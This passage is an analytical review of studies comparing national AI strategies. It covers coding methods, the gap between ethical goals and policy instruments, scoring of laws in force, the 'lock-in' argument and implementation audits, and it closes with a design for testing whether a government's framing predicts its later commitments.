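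Their claim that strategies have become more alike since 2020 is less well supported than the counts. They charted how often each item appeared in each year, but 18 of the strategies date from 2019 and only five from 2025, so almost everything seems to peak in 2019. Percentages would not have helped much, because only three strategies date from 2017 and a single document would change that year's figure by 33 percentage points. The sample is also fairly old, with 51 of the 74 strategies dating from 2022 or earlier.

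The regional results are more useful for comparing wording with commitments. The European Commission and the EU's member states agree on economic leadership, skills and the need for regulation. The Commission puts more emphasis on diversity and inclusion than most members do, while the members mention human rights and national security more often. Some of these differences may be due to timing, since the researchers treat the Commission's 2025 industrial plan as the current EU strategy and many national strategies are years older. The AI Act applies in every member state, whatever its own strategy emphasizes.

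African governments follow their regional strategy most closely, although the African Union's strategy is not binding. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists used it as a template. Nordic and Baltic governments share broad values but few practical measures. Similar wording can therefore come from borrowing and need not mean that governments reached the same decision independently or intend to do the same things.

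### Whether goals come with means

A strategy that connects its ethical goals to a law or a budget is more credible than one that only lists them. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, by Mohammad Hossein Azin and Hessam Zandhessami (July 2025), scores the connection between each goal and each policy instrument from 0 to 3. A pair scores 0 if either part is missing, 1 if both appear without any connection, 2 if the text implies a connection, and 3 if it explains one. A strategy that promises ethical AI in one chapter and new regulation in another would score 1 for that pair, or 3 if it explained how the regulation would enforce the ethics.

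Two people coded each strategy independently, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa, which measures agreement between coders beyond chance, was 0.78 for finding goals and instruments and 0.72 for scoring the connections. If the coders would have agreed half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.78 means they agreed 89 percent of the time, which is respectable for such a subjective task.

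Economic competitiveness is a goal in 95 percent of the strategies and ethical AI in 85 percent. The gap in follow-through is wider, with 85 percent of strategies explicitly connecting competitiveness to research funding and 68 percent connecting ethics to regulation. Ethical goals also most often lacked a matching instrument or practical detail. This only partly supports the charge of ethics washing, because in a sample of 20 the gap between 85 and 68 percent is three or four countries.

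The size of Azin and Zandhessami's sample is not entirely clear. They write of "15-20" strategies but list 20, and they describe trends up to 2025 although nothing on the list is later than September 2021. They report that 45 percent of strategies have a national security goal, more than double Faveri and Bhasin's 20 percent. The smaller sample contains more large powers and the two teams defined their categories differently, so anyone who quotes a single figure for national strategies in general should also give the sample.

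A strategy that connects goals to instruments is still only a plan. Britain's strategy was among the four most coherent, along with those of Finland, Canada and Germany, yet Britain has no binding duties for frontier developers. China's strategy connected fewer of its goals to instruments, but China has since made many binding rules. A well-organized strategy may show that officials can plan, but they can plan carefully for voluntary arrangements as well as for binding rules.

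### Scoring what governments have in force

Prabhakar and colleagues proposed a way round this problem in August 2026. They would score everything official that a government has adopted by a fixed date, rather than a strategy. This would include laws, budgets, guidance and the powers of public bodies. Their framework has 25 criteria in five categories, each scored from 1 to 5. An evaluator must cite the provision behind each score and distinguish between finding no provision and being unable to tell whether one exists, for example because a document isn't available in a language they can read reliably.

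In their example, which scores legal force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5, and Singapore's general framework for AI governance would get 2 because nobody has to follow it. Singapore's framework could score higher than either on other criteria, since its guidance may describe good practice in more detail than a broadly worded statute. Readers who judge how serious a policy is by whether it is a law will miss these differences, as will readers who treat all official documents alike.

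The overall score is less informative. By default it is the average of the five category scores, and enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it makes up one thirtieth of the total. If a government's enforceability score fell from 5 to 1 and nothing else changed, its overall score would drop by only 0.13 points. Human oversight, the criterion closest to control, makes up one twenty-fifth of the total, so the same fall would lower the overall score by 0.16. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to start with the category scores.

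They selected eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China, the EU and Britain, but left full scoring to later work, so there is no ranking yet. If independent evaluators apply the framework, the results would provide the half of the evidence that studies of strategies lack.

### Earlier studies of earlier texts

The older comparisons need more caution because governments have since replaced many of the documents they covered. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Spain and the United States have all published newer strategies. But enough time has passed to see what some of the old wording led to.

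Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma (2022), in *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations*, examined how 12 AI strategies collected up to May 2020 describe people. They looked for eight subjects, including the kind of society a government wants, the effects on jobs and human rights, public engagement, and whether people with different abilities can use the technology. The EU and France covered all eight, the United States five, Britain and Japan four each, and China three.

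Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma assessed what the strategies argued instead of counting their headings. The Chinese strategy mentions the public's role, for instance, but they gave it no credit for public engagement because officials were to persuade people of AI's benefits rather than ask them what they wanted. This method is better suited to finding frames than word counting is, though its results depend heavily on who reads the strategies. The two researchers found that most strategies were about building technology, and much less about how people would live with it.

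The phrase "human-centric" was especially unreliable. Finnish officials used it, without defining it, for the wellbeing of citizens, companies and society, and for people's control over their data. In the EU's early papers it included helping people make informed decisions and pursue their own aims, but by the Commission's 2020 white paper, in the researchers' reading, it meant little more than respect for basic rights. A coder who recorded only that the phrase was present would have missed this change.

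Two of the strategies contain stronger coexistence wording than their governments use now. South Korea's 2016 plan suggested changing the law to deal with "electronic persons", artificial agents with legal rights and responsibilities. Japan's 2017 strategy planned for general-purpose robots to be "utilized as family members in daily life". Neither government put its idea into the AI law it passed eight or more years later, so the wording did not predict the law in these two cases. The Korean AI Basic Act creates no electronic persons, and Japanese ministers now insist that people should keep responsibility for decisions.

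Global Partners Digital, a human rights organization in London, reviewed national strategies in 2020 and 2021 and found that those mentioning human rights often gave few specifics about protecting them. This fits the later finding that ethical goals lack detail, and suggests that the result is not just due to how one team coded the documents.

Other researchers studied 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 and grouped governments by the main role each gave the state: development, control or promotion. They first listed 13 functions by hand, such as regulation, education and support for business, and sorted them under the three roles. They then used a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together, to estimate each role's share of the text, and averaged this with its share of the functions. For Lithuania, promotion made up 40 percent of the functions and 35 percent of the text.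 The average, 37.5 percent, was higher than for either of the other roles, so the researchers put Lithuania in the promotion group.

The control group consisted mostly of EU countries. The promotion group included the United States, Britain and Singapore, and the development group included China, Japan, South Korea and Russia. These groups only partly match the countries' current laws. The EU now has binding duties for frontier developers, while Britain, Singapore and the American federal government do not. But the development group contains both South Korea, whose law imposes duties on companies, and Japan, whose law sets no fines. Ireland and Lithuania are in the promotion group, yet the AI Act applies there as it does in the EU countries of the control group.

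The 16 EU countries in the sample share one AI law, so as evidence they are closer to one case than to 16. The researchers also knew about the draft AI Act when they interpreted their results, which could have made a link between European strategies and control look more natural. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have also grouped strategies into clusters. Clusters show which texts resemble one another, but not whether the governments that wrote them later acted alike.

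### Do strategies create the futures they describe?

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) make the fullest argument that the wording of strategies has effects of its own. They studied official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found nearly the same story in all four, in which AI is an unstoppable historical force, the country has to adopt it to prosper and compete, and leaders must step in to guide it because the future is uncertain.

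The four governments then describe quite different futures. German officials wrote of ethical AI in manufacturing. The French wanted AI to serve humanity, and President Macron warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control. In American documents from Trump's first term, a free market and patriotic workers would keep the country great. Bareis and Katzenbach think a 2021 text from Biden's administration continued this nationalist story. Chinese officials hoped AI would detect changes in public psychology early and so maintain social stability.

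According to Bareis and Katzenbach, these visions can become real through something like the following steps.

1. A leader makes a public promise about AI, which gives other people expectations.
2. The government backs the promise with research money, new institutions and rules.
3. Companies and researchers organize their work around that support.
4. Changing direction becomes expensive, and the leader's reputation suffers if the promise fails.

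They call the result "lock-in". They concede that the process is not a straight line, because visions meet resistance, lawsuits and changes of government.

The argument is plausible, especially for spending, because a minister's speech can lead to the creation of a real laboratory. But Bareis and Katzenbach analysed the strategies' arguments and did not track later spending, so their evidence supports the promise better than the lock-in. Their argument would be weaker if governments regularly kept their visions without funding them, or if countries with very different visions spent their money in much the same way.

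The record since 2021 is mixed. Biden's vision of safe and trustworthy AI did not lock in his reporting duty, which Trump cancelled. But the American testing body survived under a new name, and its British counterpart has kept working through three changes of wording. Staff and budgets seem to outlast the language used to justify them. France is harder to explain, because its humanist strategy of 2018 did not stop it from opposing binding rules for the most general models in 2023, when it had a promising developer of its own. Bareis and Katzenbach could reply that they study how a country brings AI into its society, not how strictly it regulates developers. That is fair, but it means their theory explains little about control, evaluation or oversight.

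Stefka Schmid, Bao-Chau Pham and Anna-Katharina Ferl, by contrast, find that American, Chinese and European visions of AI share more than the rhetoric suggests. If they are right, the contrast between "dominance" and "people-centred" is partly superficial and should be a poor guide to what governments do. The similar American and Chinese scores for control and evaluation of advanced AI fit this reading. The much higher European scores might count against it, but only if the gap remained after allowing for the EU's few frontier developers and its habit of detailed regulation.

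The two readings partly agree, since Bareis and Katzenbach also found one story beneath four visions. A third possibility is that a country's institutions produce both its language and its policies. *Who Can Change Course?* summarizes work by Hine and Floridi (2024) that connects American and Chinese AI policy to each country's values and political system. If institutions do produce both, wording could predict commitments quite well without causing them, but it would add little for someone who already understood the political system.

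### From promises to implementation

In December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University published an audit of whether agencies had carried out two executive orders and a statute on AI. They found public evidence of implementation for fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. One of the orders required agencies to publish plans describing their powers to regulate AI, and 88 percent of the agencies the team examined had not done so.

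That order was Trump's 2019 order on maintaining American leadership in AI, which outlined the national strategy of the time. A researcher who coded only its text would have recorded a firm instruction to agencies but not how many ignored it. The audit may have missed agencies that complied without publishing anything. It also covers only one country, so it cannot show whether governments that write about leadership keep their promises better or worse than those that write about care. The Toronto scores for G7 and G20 promises cover more governments, but they measure only compliance, not framing.

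*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the legal form of AI rules and their practical force also diverge outside the United States, in Japan, Chile and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers recorded which bodies existed and what powers they held, but not whether those bodies had the staff, money or technical skill to use their powers. They recommend fieldwork to find out whether the reports that companies must file reach anyone and lead to any action. Four of the AI bills they tracked, in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, were still in committee, so there was little practice to study yet in those countries.

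### What a direct test would need

None of the comparisons described here tests whether a government's framing predicts its later commitments. Most measure wording but not conduct, and the Stanford audit measures conduct without comparing framings.

1. **Dated texts.** Researchers would have to record when each text appeared and when the government took each decision, and count only wording that came first.
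2. **Blind coding.** At least two people would classify each text without knowing which laws followed. They should work in the original language, with the names of countries and leaders removed where possible. A coder who knows that the EU passed the AI Act may take "human-centric" more seriously in a European strategy than in an Indian one.
3. **Outcomes measured later.** A separate team, which had not read the strategies, would score each government's commitments after a fixed period, perhaps three years. It would use laws, budgets and enforcement records, and check whether a promised institute had actually opened.
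4. **Controls for the rival explanations.** Besides hosting, legal tradition and recent incidents, the study should allow for the commitments the government had already made, since a country with strict rules in one year will probably have them three years later.

Researchers could then forecast each government's commitment score twice, once from the controls alone and once from the controls and the framing. The fairest comparison uses governments whose data did not help build either forecast. Suppose the first forecast misses the true score by 0.9 levels on average and the second by 0.85. The wording would have added almost nothing, even if stewardship texts and high scores often occurred together. If the second forecast missed by only 0.4, the wording would be worth reading closely, although an unmeasured factor could still explain both the wording and the score.

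Much of the material needed to test whether wording predicts action already exists. Faveri and Bhasin have collected dated passages from 74 strategies, though someone would have to code them again for human control and coexistence. Prabhakar and colleagues have a method for scoring what is in force. They say that testing whether a policy's design predicts its implementation would require evidence over time and a way to identify causes. The middle-power researchers propose repeating their mapping after twelve months, which would begin to supply the evidence over time.

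The main obstacle is the small number of independent cases. Two countries host most of the leading developers, and the 27 EU members count as roughly one case. Most other governments have made no binding commitments on frontier models, so there is little variation to explain. Researchers could find more variation by studying a wider range of outcomes, such as rules for AI in hiring or the budgets of testing institutes. They could also follow the same governments through several strategies.
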